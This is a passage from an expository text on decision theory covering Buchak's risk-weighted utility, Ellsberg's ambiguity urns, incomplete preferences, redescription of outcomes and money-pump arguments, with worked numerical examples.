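That is a fair defence of the theory as an account of idealised cases, but it makes the theory somewhat less appealing. Buchak's rule was meant to show that ordinary cautious people are rational, and ordinary people always face other risks. The same problem threatens her explanation of why people refuse small bets, since an agent who refuses a bet on its own may have to accept it once she considers the other risks in her life.

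### Unwelcome information

An agent who follows Buchak's rule may prefer not to learn something relevant to her choice, even if the information is free. Suppose she is about to choose between Sure and Mixed, with the utilities and risk function used earlier. Someone who has seen the ticket offers to tell her whether its number is between 1 and 89.

If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, she must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will take it. Accepting the offer therefore gives her the same chances of the same prizes as Mixed, which scores 0.9901. If she refuses, she can take Sure, which scores 1, so she would even pay a little to avoid finding out.

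Free information never puts an expected utility maximiser in this position if it affects only her choice. An option's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answer is. If she picks the best option after each answer, her expected utility can't be lower than if she had picked one option in advance. At worst the information is useless, as it would be here, because with these utilities she would take Mixed anyway.

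A defender of Buchak's rule can reply that accepting the offer is risky, because one answer will lead the agent to gamble and she may then end up with nothing. If it was reasonable to give up Mixed to avoid that possibility, it is also reasonable to refuse an offer that brings it back. She could plan to hear the answer and take Sure regardless, but she would then have to keep to the plan when she prefers the gamble. The charge that Allais choosers can be exploited relies on the same conflict between a plan and a later preference.

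The reply shows that her refusal is consistent, but the refusal is still an awkward consequence. We usually trust a decision more when the person making it knows more, yet she has to protect herself against a choice she would make with better information and the same values. Someone drawn to the Allais choices but with no settled view about r could reasonably count this against those choices.

Her other risks can lead her to choose much as an expected utility maximiser would, so such refusals may be rare. But then the rule does less to justify the caution that made it attractive.

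## The case from unknown probabilities and incomparable options

Buchak's agent has one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and departs from expected utility theory only in how she combines them. Other critics doubt that a rational agent must have these numbers. An agent's evidence may not favour any one probability function, or her values may not favour any one utility function. These critics think her preferences may reasonably reflect this.

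### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
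|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Black** | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| **Red or yellow** | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| **Black or yellow** | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer Red to Black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 for Red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

No probabilities fit both preferences. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet is its probability of winning.

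Red ≻ Black requires P(red) > P(black).

"Black or yellow" ≻ "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and hence **P(black) > P(red)**.

Changing the utilities doesn't help, because any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing gives the same two inequalities. Buchak's risk function doesn't help either, because when there are only two prizes, her agent never prefers the bet with the lower probability of winning. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in each pair pay the same.

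In Ellsberg's other example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour they are betting on. Many would still bet on red from that urn if it held only 49 red balls, so they are not just using the known chance to break a tie.

Ellsberg attributed these choices to what he called ambiguity, which depends on how much information someone has, how reliable it is and whether parts of it conflict. Two events can seem equally likely to a person even when she has good evidence about one and almost none about the other. He expected ambiguity to matter in judging the results of a research programme, the performance of a new president or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

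### Violating an axiom deliberately

Friedman and Savage had invited their readers to agree that nobody would deliberately violate the axioms. Ellsberg tested this informally, mostly on colleagues, by asking them to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Raiffa tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. Others were dismayed to find that they wanted to keep their choices, but did so anyway. Ellsberg wrote that such people violate the axioms "deliberately, without apology".

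Ellsberg imagines a defender of the axioms objecting that people who violate them count the bad possibilities twice. Their best estimate of the probabilities already includes everything they know, so they should act on it. The violator replies that she knows how little her estimate is based on. She would rely on it to bet pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how badly she could expect to do if another reasonable estimate were right. Ellsberg calls this conservatism rather than pessimism, because she doesn't believe that the worst is likely.

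The reply explains what she is doing, but the defender can object that the urn might contain many black balls as easily as few, so it is unclear why her ignorance should count against a bet on black and never in its favour. Ellsberg admitted that the rationale was not "uniquely compelling" and that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had made him question it, but he thought the arguments on the other side were no more compelling.

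According to Ellsberg, Savage was one of the people who kept their choices after reflection. Zappia (2018), in *Rationality under uncertainty*, dates this test to February 1958 and finds no sign in Savage's publications or surviving letters that he denied Ellsberg's account. Savage never discussed the urns in print, but he had written in his 1954 book that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that he knew of no way to make this distinction precise.

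Savage said more in his letters. In March 1962 Bruno de Finetti asked him whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage had been inconsistent. Savage answered that Ellsberg was intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject, and that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. Two months later Savage told the economist William Fellner, who had made a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on his own theory as a guide to rational choice. In 1963 he told Fellner that he found his own assumptions unsatisfactory in some ways but could not build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He hoped he would recognise a better system if one appeared.

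After the lunch with Allais, Savage announced that he had corrected an error, but he made no such announcement about Ellsberg's urns. His silence weakens the suggestion that anyone who understands the sure-thing principle will want to obey it everywhere. It doesn't show that he thought the violation rational, though, and he was busy at the time persuading statisticians to use precise probabilities.

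### Choosing by the worst case

Savage wanted a rival system with axioms of its own, and Ellsberg didn't have one. Gilboa and Schmeidler published one in 1989. Their agent has a set of probability functions instead of one. She works out each option's expected utility under every function in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

For Ellsberg's urn, suppose the set contains every function that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. Red always has an expected utility of 1/3, while Black's falls to 0 in the worst case, if the urn has no black balls. "Black or yellow" always has 2/3, while "red or yellow" falls to 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. So she prefers Red to Black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), which are the common preferences.

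Ellsberg's own rule was less extreme. It combines the worst case with the agent's best estimate, according to how confident she is in that estimate:

value = ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility)

Here ρ is 1 if she has complete confidence in her estimate and 0 if she has none. In the table, her best estimate is that all three colours are equally likely.

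| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Value if ρ = ¼ | Value if ρ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Black** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| **Red or yellow** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| **Black or yellow** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

As her confidence rises, the gap within each pair shrinks, and when ρ reaches 1 she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

The value of ρ also determines how much she would sacrifice to avoid ambiguity. Suppose we remove red balls from the urn one at a time, while she still thinks that about 30 of the other 60 are black. She prefers Red to Black as long as more than 30ρ red balls remain. If ρ is ¾, she switches to Black when fewer than 23 are left, and if ρ is ¼, when fewer than eight are left. If ρ is 0, she would rather bet on a single red ball than on black.

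Few people would call that last preference prudent. A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the set need not contain every possible mixture. If the agent is sure that the urn contains at least 20 black balls, she switches to Black when fewer than 20 red balls remain. But she then has to decide which mixtures to include, and her evidence may not determine that any better than it determined a single probability.

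Ellsberg noticed that his rule would often favour familiar actions, even very risky ones, over innovations with unclear probabilities. He accepted that some people would consider this a flaw in the rule.

### Hedging, learning and betting

Tossing a coin can remove the ambiguity. In some of Raiffa's experiments, students could choose which colour to bet on. Someone facing the unknown urn of red and black balls could therefore toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and black after tails. If a proportion q of the balls are red, her chance of winning is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ whatever q is, so she has no reason to pay extra for the 50–50 urn. As Zappia reports, Ellsberg replied in his 1962 doctoral thesis that this experiment was "crucially different", because his own questions fix the colour in advance.

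A coin also sharpens the objection to the choices from the three-colour urn. Consider two packages:

- Red if the coin lands heads, and "black or yellow" if it lands tails.
- Black if the coin lands heads, and "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

Whatever ball comes out, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 50% chance of $100. Yet someone with the common preferences prefers the first package's bet whichever way the coin lands. If the sure-thing principle is right, she should therefore prefer the first package, even though both give her the same chance of winning.

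A worst-case agent can reply that the bets in the second package hedge each other. If the urn has few black balls, Black is less likely to win and "red or yellow" is more likely to win, so the two bets together are unambiguous, though each is ambiguous alone. This position is consistent, but the agent must then concede that an option's value depends on how its parts combine across events, which Savage's defenders deny.

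New information can also reverse her preferences. Before the draw, she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3, if all 60 other balls are black, to 1, if none are. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. By the worst-case rule she now prefers the bet that wins on red, which is "red or yellow". If she had instead learned that the ball was yellow, both bets would have won and she would have been indifferent. So she starts out preferring a bet that she knows she will not prefer once she learns whether the ball is yellow. Critics such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein have objected to theories of this kind because of problems with updating.

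She can answer that she wanted "black or yellow" for its known 2/3 chance of winning, and that she loses this advantage when she hears the news. She could also decide in advance to keep the bet whatever she hears, but she would then have to stick to her plan when she prefers another option, as Buchak's agent sometimes must.

Another difficulty concerns learning from samples. Suppose someone draws 30 balls from the urn, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets 20 black balls and 10 red. This is very strong evidence that the urn contains more than one black ball, but it isn't proof. If the agent's set contains a separate probability function for each possible mixture, and she updates each function on the sample, the worst-case chance of black is still only 1 in 90. An expected utility maximiser who gives every mixture some initial weight avoids this, because Bayes's rule moves the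 weight to the mixtures that made the sample likely. Ellsberg expected samples to shrink the set of reasonable functions and raise confidence in the best estimate. That seems sensible, but his theory has no rule for when a function stops being reasonable.

De Finetti measured a person's degree of belief by the price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the ball is black, and small sums of money matter equally to the agent. If she follows the worst-case rule, she would pay nothing for the ticket but would want at least 67 cents to sell one. In his thesis, Ellsberg saw no reason why she should be willing to take either side at the same price.

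Her behavior is harder to defend when she refuses to pay 10 cents for a black ticket and then refuses to pay 10 cents for a yellow one, since the two together would cost 20 cents and give her a 2/3 chance of $1. She would gladly buy both at once, and if she already had one she would pay up to 67 cents for the other. Her defenders can say that the tickets hedge each other, so she should consider them together. But offers often arrive one at a time, and then this advice works only if she can foresee the later ones.

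### Options that an agent cannot compare

An agent's values can be as unsettled as her beliefs. Suppose a graduate is offered a research post, A, and a post as a country doctor, B. She has thought about both and prefers neither to the other. She may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

A small improvement can distinguish these. Let A+ be the research post with a slightly better laboratory, which she prefers to A. If she is indifferent between A and B, then A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, so by transitivity A+ ≻ B. The same holds for any improvement she prefers, however small. If she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

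Someone who accepts completeness might reply that she either prefers one post or is indifferent, but doesn't know which. The test can't exclude this, but it becomes less plausible if she knows all about both posts, has plenty of time to think, and remains undecided after several improvements that she clearly values. According to Hara and colleagues, the argument that a rational agent need not have complete preferences goes back to the economists Robert Aumann, in 1962, and Truman Bewley, in 1986.

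Such an agent has no single utility function, but she need not give up expected utility altogether. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a theorem for preferences over lotteries that satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but perhaps not completeness. As Hara and colleagues state the result for a compact set of prizes, there is a set of utility functions such that

L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂) for every function in the set

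She strictly prefers L₁ if at least one of these inequalities is strict. If one function ranks L₁ higher and another ranks it lower, she can't compare the two lotteries.

The continuity condition has to change because the earlier version required some lottery between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle option. Suppose that two utility functions both assign 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst, but one assigns 0.5 to a middle option and the other assigns 0.3. A lottery that gives the best option with probability α and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of α on both functions, so no value of α makes it exactly as good as the middle option. The new condition requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, and both sequences approach a limit, then the first limit is at least as good as the second.

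Suppose two functions represent the graduate's preferences, one for how interesting a post is and one for how much good she would do in it.

| | Interest | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| **A+** | 10 | 4 |
| **A** | 9 | 3 |
| **B** | 4 | 9 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they give opposite rankings of A and B, and of A+ and B, so the better laboratory doesn't give her a preference between A+ and B. She still averages each function's values by probability. A coin toss between A+ and B scores 7 on the first function and 6.5 on the second, while a coin toss between A and B scores 6.5 and 6. She therefore prefers the toss that includes A+, as independence requires.

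We could also apply this unanimity rule to Ellsberg's urn. Some of the agent's probability functions favour Red and others favour Black, so she has no preference between those two bets, or between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". She may take the two bets with known chances, but her preferences don't require it. She gives up completeness and keeps the sure-thing principle, whereas the worst-case agent does the opposite.

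The worst-case rule is much harder to apply to values. The lowest scores of A+ and B are both 4, so the rule ranks the two posts equally. But the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. If we multiply the scores for good done by ten, they still represent the same preferences, yet the lowest scores become 10 for A+ and 4 for B. Probabilities do not raise this problem, because each one gives an expected value on the same utility scale.

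In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) derives a set of utility functions without using lotteries. The construction starts with exchanges that the agent considers at least as good as making no exchange, such as giving up A for A+, and lets them be added together. A utility function is admissible if it gives none of these exchanges a negative value. Aryal proves that, when there are finitely many options, one is at least as good as another exactly when every admissible function gives it at least as much utility. The agent's preferences therefore determine the set, so the theorist doesn't have to choose it.

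Without lotteries, however, the set is very large. If we know only that the graduate prefers A+ to A, the set includes every function that gives A+ at least as high a number as A, whatever number it gives B. Aryal also intends the construction to cover intransitive preferences, but it loses information about them. If an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, every admissible function gives all three the same number, which represents her as indifferent between them.

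### Whether having to choose creates a ranking

The graduate can't take both posts, and doing nothing would also be a choice. A defender of completeness may therefore say that she will end up with a ranking anyway. On this view, if she takes B when she could have had A+, she shows that she considers B at least as good, and enough such choices would rank all her options.

This argument works only if preference is just choice. If preference is a judgement, taking B shows only that she had to take something. She may be just as ready to take A+ tomorrow, so her choices need not form a stable ranking.

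A more persuasive version of the objection is that she ought to make up her mind. She could give interest a weight w and good done a weight of 1 − w, which produces these totals:

A+: 4 + 6w  A: 3 + 6w  B: 9 − 5w

If w is above 6/11, both research posts beat the doctor's post. If it is below 5/11, the doctor's post beats both. Between those values, the doctor's post ranks below A+ and above A. Choosing a weight would give her a complete ranking, but her values might not determine which weight to choose. Gilboa makes the same complaint about probabilities. A decision based on one probability function will be consistent, but it will also be arbitrary if the evidence doesn't support that function over many others.

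Bradley thinks expected utility theory is essentially correct for someone who has reached a precise judgement about everything relevant to her choice, but he denies that rationality requires her to have an opinion about everything. Moscati and Zappia, in *Between Worlds*, report that Savage's version of the theory is still the mainstream view, although several models developed since the 1980s can account for choices like Ellsberg's.

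The objection is stronger when the graduate faces several choices in a row. She might give up A+ for B, and later B for A, which leaves her with a post she considers worse than her first. This possibility is the basis of the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences. She can avoid it by remembering that she once had A+ and refusing A, but her later choices must then depend on what she has already turned down.

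Bradley tries to base imprecise attitudes on preferences that an agent could extend coherently, which suggests a way to distinguish the graduate from Ellsberg's bettor. The graduate could fill the gaps in her ranking, for instance by settling on a weight of one half, without giving up any preference she already has. She would then satisfy all the axioms. The bettor who prefers Red and "black or yellow" can't do this, because no probability function fits both preferences. Defending her requires a reason to reject the sure-thing principle when the probabilities are unknown, not just the claim that a rational agent may leave some questions open.

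## Whether redescribing the outcomes removes the violation

Some defenders of expected utility think the Allais chooser needs no new decision rule, because she hasn't broken the sure-thing principle. They deny that winning nothing with Mixed is the same outcome as winning nothing with Ten. With Mixed, she could have had a million for certain and may regret turning it down, whereas with Ten she would probably have won nothing whatever she chose.

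### The tickets with a new label

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Mixed** | $1 million | $5 million | $0 after passing up a sure million |
| **Eleven** | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Ten** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In the original table, the two choices differed only on tickets 1–89. They now differ on ticket 100 as well, so the sure-thing principle no longer requires the agent to prefer the corresponding option in both. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and $0 after passing up a sure million has a utility of −2.

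EU(Sure) = 1

EU(Mixed) = 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99

EU(Eleven) = 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

EU(Ten) = 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

She maximises expected utility by taking Sure and then Ten. But the more she wants the larger prize, the stronger her regret has to be. If $5 million has a utility of 2, the regretful outcome needs a utility below −9. She would then prefer getting nothing for certain to a 90% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of that outcome, and few people who make the Allais choices would claim to feel regret that strongly.

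She might also care about differences other than regret. *Why MEU?* describes a case in which the draw takes place after her death and the money goes to her children, who never learn about the choice. Nobody would feel regret, yet she may still prefer Sure and Ten. The textbook argues that if she cares about whether her choices are risky, the outcome should include the fact that she took an avoidable risk.

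An example from Mark Machina makes this kind of redescription look natural. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child directly. If the outcomes are only "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of the other two options, so it can't be higher than both. But she cares about fairness, so Ben winning a fair toss is a different outcome for her from Ben being picked. It would be strange to call her irrational because the outcomes were described without mentioning fairness.

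### If every difference counts

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless we distinguish staying at home when he could have gone to Rome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. With that distinction, he ranks the first kind of staying at home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second kind.

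Someone with no such reasons could use the same defence. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can say that tea when the alternative is coffee is a different outcome from tea when the alternative is juice. If we always allow this, no pattern of choice violates transitivity, and he can't use the axiom to find a mistake in his own preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Tversky's warning that without constraints the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Piper made a similar charge against revealed preference theory. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises attempts to protect transitivity and other requirements in this way.

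*Why MEU?* accepts that no behaviour by itself conflicts with the theory, but points out that scientists usually test a hypothesis together with background assumptions. We often know what people want. For example, players in a world chess championship want to win, so a player who knowingly makes a losing move is probably not maximising expected utility. Realists and interpretivists can give this answer because they have evidence about desires beyond the choice in question. The answer is less useful to constructivists, who have only the agent's preferences to go on.

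The textbook also includes a puzzle about whether someone should bang her head against a wall if she wants to avoid maximising expected utility more than she wants to avoid pain. If leaving her head alone has the higher expected utility, then banging it would satisfy her stronger desire, so banging it must have the higher expected utility. But if banging it has the higher expected utility, then leaving it alone would satisfy both desires, so leaving it alone must have the higher expected utility. The options can't tie either, because both would then maximise expected utility, and the pain would make banging her head worse. So there is no consistent answer if she knows the expected utility of each option. Even a very permissive theorist therefore can't always count deviation from the theory as one more thing an agent might want.

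### Broome's restriction and Hampton's objection

Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if it is rational to want to avoid cowardice. The tea drinker has no comparable reason, so his preferences remain cyclic. The Allais chooser has obeyed the sure-thing principle if it is rational to mind having passed up a sure million, and has broken it otherwise. Applying the axiom therefore requires a judgement about what is worth caring about.

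Broome uses this result against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If we can't tell whether preferences are coherent without knowing which ones are rational, coherence can't be the only test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks this argument has some force but doesn't undermine moderate Humeanism.

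In her 1994 article *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, Jean Hampton denies that expected utility theory is neutral about people's ends. Gauthier and others regard it as a theory of means, which helps people pursue their ends whatever those ends are. If someone makes the Allais choices because avoiding risk is one of her ends, a theory of means ought to accept that end. A theorist who leaves risk out of the outcomes and then calls her inconsistent has rejected it.

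One could stay neutral by letting the agent decide. The philosopher James Dreier objected that a reason someone could have for a preference may not be this agent's reason, and his work suggests distinguishing outcomes only when she prefers one to the other. If the tea drinker admits that he doesn't care what else was on offer, his preferences still form a cycle. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this principle to Broome's but doubt that we can always apply it. An Allais chooser may say she would regret taking Mixed but not agree that the table should list winning nothing as two different outcomes. The principle also gives us no grounds for criticising a tea drinker who does care what else was on offer.

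### Three kinds of case

Baccelli and Mongin want more from a redescription than a plausible label, because relabelling the table stops the sure-thing principle from applying but doesn't explain why anyone would choose Sure and Ten. They ask whether a redescription can be part of a full theory of choice that implies the troublesome preferences while the axiom still constrains some preferences.

Their first example, from Amartya Sen, involves no risk. Someone takes the smaller of two slices of cake, but when a third, larger slice is added, she takes the middle one, because she thinks it rude to take the largest. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura developed a theory in which a norm first excludes some options and the agent chooses among the rest. When there are only two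 slices, the norm excludes the larger one, so a version of the rule that covers only permissible options doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin consider this a partial success, because the theory is properly worked out but she satisfies the rule trivially.

They think redescription fails in the Allais case. The relabelled table is incomplete, because someone who would regret Mixed on ticket 100 should also regret Sure on tickets 90–99, where Mixed would have paid $5 million. Under one theory of regret, she should find the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option with the smallest. The largest regret is u(5) − u(1) for Sure and u(1) − u(0) for Mixed. The values are the same for Eleven and Ten respectively, because she compares the options ticket by ticket and tickets 1–89 cause no regret. So if she strictly prefers Sure, she must also prefer Eleven.

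With disappointment, she instead compares a result with what the same option might have paid. Baccelli and Mongin adapt a theory by David Bell in which disappointment depends on how far a prize falls short of the option's average. Mixed pays $1.39 million on average and Ten pays $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with Mixed. They then mistakenly claim that an agent who looks only at each option's worst result will choose Sure and Ten. She would choose Eleven over Ten, because Eleven pays only $0.11 million on average, which makes winning nothing less disappointing.

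The Allais pattern can still appear if she averages over all the results. Suppose each million is worth one unit to her, and she subtracts 1.1 units for each million by which a prize falls short of the average.

| Option | Average prize, in millions | Average shortfall, in millions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mixed** | 1.39 | 0.361 | 0.993 |
| **Eleven** | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
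| **Ten** | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.005 |

With these utilities, the cost has to be between about 1.08 and 1.11 units, though other ways of measuring disappointment allow more room.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that theories of regret keep the sure-thing principle but don't produce the Allais pattern, while theories of disappointment produce the pattern but violate the principle. They are right about disappointment if outcomes are sums of money. But someone who favours redescription can say that $1 million is a different outcome when it comes from a gamble with an average payoff of $1.39 million. Sure and Mixed then no longer share any outcomes on tickets 1–89, so the principle doesn't apply to them. This saves the principle only in the trivial way that Baccelli and Mongin complain about.

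Ellsberg's urn gives the best result. In their simplified version, the urn contains three numbered balls. Ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 may each be black or yellow, so there are four possible urns. In theories of second-order expected utility, the agent works out a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, applies a curve to the results, and averages them. If she considers the four urns and the three balls equally likely and the curve is a square root, the bets have these values:

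| Bet | Chance of winning in the four urns | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.577 |
| **Black** | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.493 |
| **Red or yellow** | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.803 |
| **Black or yellow** | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.816 |

She prefers to bet on Red and on "black or yellow", as most people do. The sure-thing principle applies to her uncertainty about which urn she has and to her uncertainty about which ball she will draw, but not to the two combined. The outcomes are still sums of money, and the theory succeeds by describing the states in more detail and weakening the axiom, so it doesn't vindicate Savage's original principle. Baccelli and Mongin think we must eventually choose between defending the principles and defending the preferences that conflict with them.

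### Putting risk in the outcomes

Pettigrew would keep the expected utility rule and still allow the risk-sensitive preferences that Buchak defends, by including the riskiness of an option in the description of its outcomes. In the earlier example, Mixed had an expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.9901. One way to reproduce Buchak's ranking is to subtract the difference, 0.0999, from the utility of every outcome of Mixed. If we also subtract 0.0979 from the utility of every outcome of Eleven, 0.18 from those of Ten and nothing from Sure, the new expected utility of each option equals its value under Buchak's rule.

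This calculation can't show that Pettigrew is right, because the same method could turn any rule that scores options into expected utility. He also needs the agent to value the absence of risk as part of what happens to her. Buchak denies that a cautious agent must do so, because the agent may care only about the prizes and be cautious in how she pursues them. The two accounts also fail Elliott's test for describing the same psychology, because we can't work out the new utilities from the old ones alone. The utility of $1 million falls from 1 to 0.9001 in Mixed but stays at 1 in Sure.

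Redescription also makes Savage's constant acts hard to understand. To compare "$0 after taking an avoidable risk" with other outcomes, the agent has to consider an act that gives her this outcome in every state, but such an act involves no risk.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method has the same problem. To measure the mother's utilities, we might ask her about a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without a draw" and "Ben gets the treat without a draw". That lottery is logically impossible, because it would itself be a draw. *Why MEU?* calls this "a genuine cost", because it removes a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising it. Bolker and Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, since the mother only has to consider the proposition that one of the two outcomes occurs, and she can do that without imagining a lottery. But that theory usually leaves her probabilities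 and utilities less definite. A realist who has other evidence about utility could accept this more easily than a constructivist.

### Counterfactual utility

Statisticians are having a similar argument about medicine. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold it from a patient it would have saved. Her utilities then depend on both what happens and what would have happened under the other treatment. Critics objected that such counterfactual utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) answer that the violation depends on how we describe the outcomes.

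In one of their examples, three lotteries each have three equally likely results:

- A gives 2, 4 or 9.
- B gives 1, 6 or 8.
- C gives 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose someone cares only about getting a higher number than the alternative would have given her, and the draws are independent. A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. If we describe her options as A, B and C, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. If we include the alternative in the description, "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A" are equally good, and the three reverse choices are equally bad. The cycle disappears, as Maurice's did. An agent's preferences over choices and all their potential results provably satisfy the axioms exactly when she maximises expected counterfactual utility.

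They also apply the theory to a version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A formula that adds regret to the value of the money can produce both preferences. But even at the lowest regret setting they cite for this result, 0.003, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. The explanation also assumes that the two lotteries in the second choice have separate draws. If a single draw decided both, with the $4,000 lottery winning on four fifths of the tickets that win $3,000, the formula would favour the same prize in both choices.

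The theorem requires the agent to rank policies that nobody could follow, such as giving the drug only to patients whom nothing else would save. Savage's theorem requires something similar. Koch and colleagues also consider a version in which each state specifies what each treatment would do for a particular patient. This version has no constant acts, because every outcome includes the state in which it occurs.

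The same counterfactual utilities can seem absurd in one case and reasonable in another. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a choice between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 1/7 chance that the safer gun would spare someone the other would kill, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. If sparing someone counts half as much in the first case as in the second, the more dangerous gun is better, since 5/42 is more than half of 1/7.

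Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must decide whether to require bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for 1/7 of defendants and causes one for 5/42. A judge who thinks it twice as important not to cause harm as to prevent it would release them without bail, and reasonable people hold this position. Koch and colleagues leave the choice of utilities and outcomes to the decision-maker. Broome's principle would limit her choice of outcomes, because she could distinguish between two outcomes only where it is rational to have a preference between them.

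## Whether deviators are bound to lose

Someone with the Allais preferences may reject every redescription of the outcomes and insist that she cares only about the money. Her critics can then try to show that violating the sure-thing principle will leave her worse off, instead of arguing about whether the principle is obvious. They use a money pump, a series of choices that leaves her with less than another available series would have, even though her preferences allow each choice. The simplest money pump works on cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

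### The dean's three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a scholar in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this because it pays much more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

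This works only if he doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. If he held the associate post at the third offer, he would exchange it for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead him back to the full professorship, $60 poorer, and he would rather keep the assistant post he has by then. So he pays $20 for the assistant post and stops. He has bought something he prefers to what he had, and nobody has exploited him. Reasoning like this, from the last choice to the first, is called backward induction.

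The dean can still get money from the scholar by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the scholar refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The scholar would accept the last offer, since he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave him with the assistant post, and he prefers the associate post, so he would accept it. His first choice is thus between the full professorship with $20 less and the associate post. He pays the $20, although he could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

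Backward induction often assumes that an agent will trust his own later rationality even after he has made a mistake, which is doubtful. Gustafsson's argument against the scholar assumes only that he trusts himself as long as he has made no mistake. If it were rational for him to refuse the first two offers, he would expect to choose rationally at the third, which would make it irrational to refuse the second. The same reasoning applies to the first.

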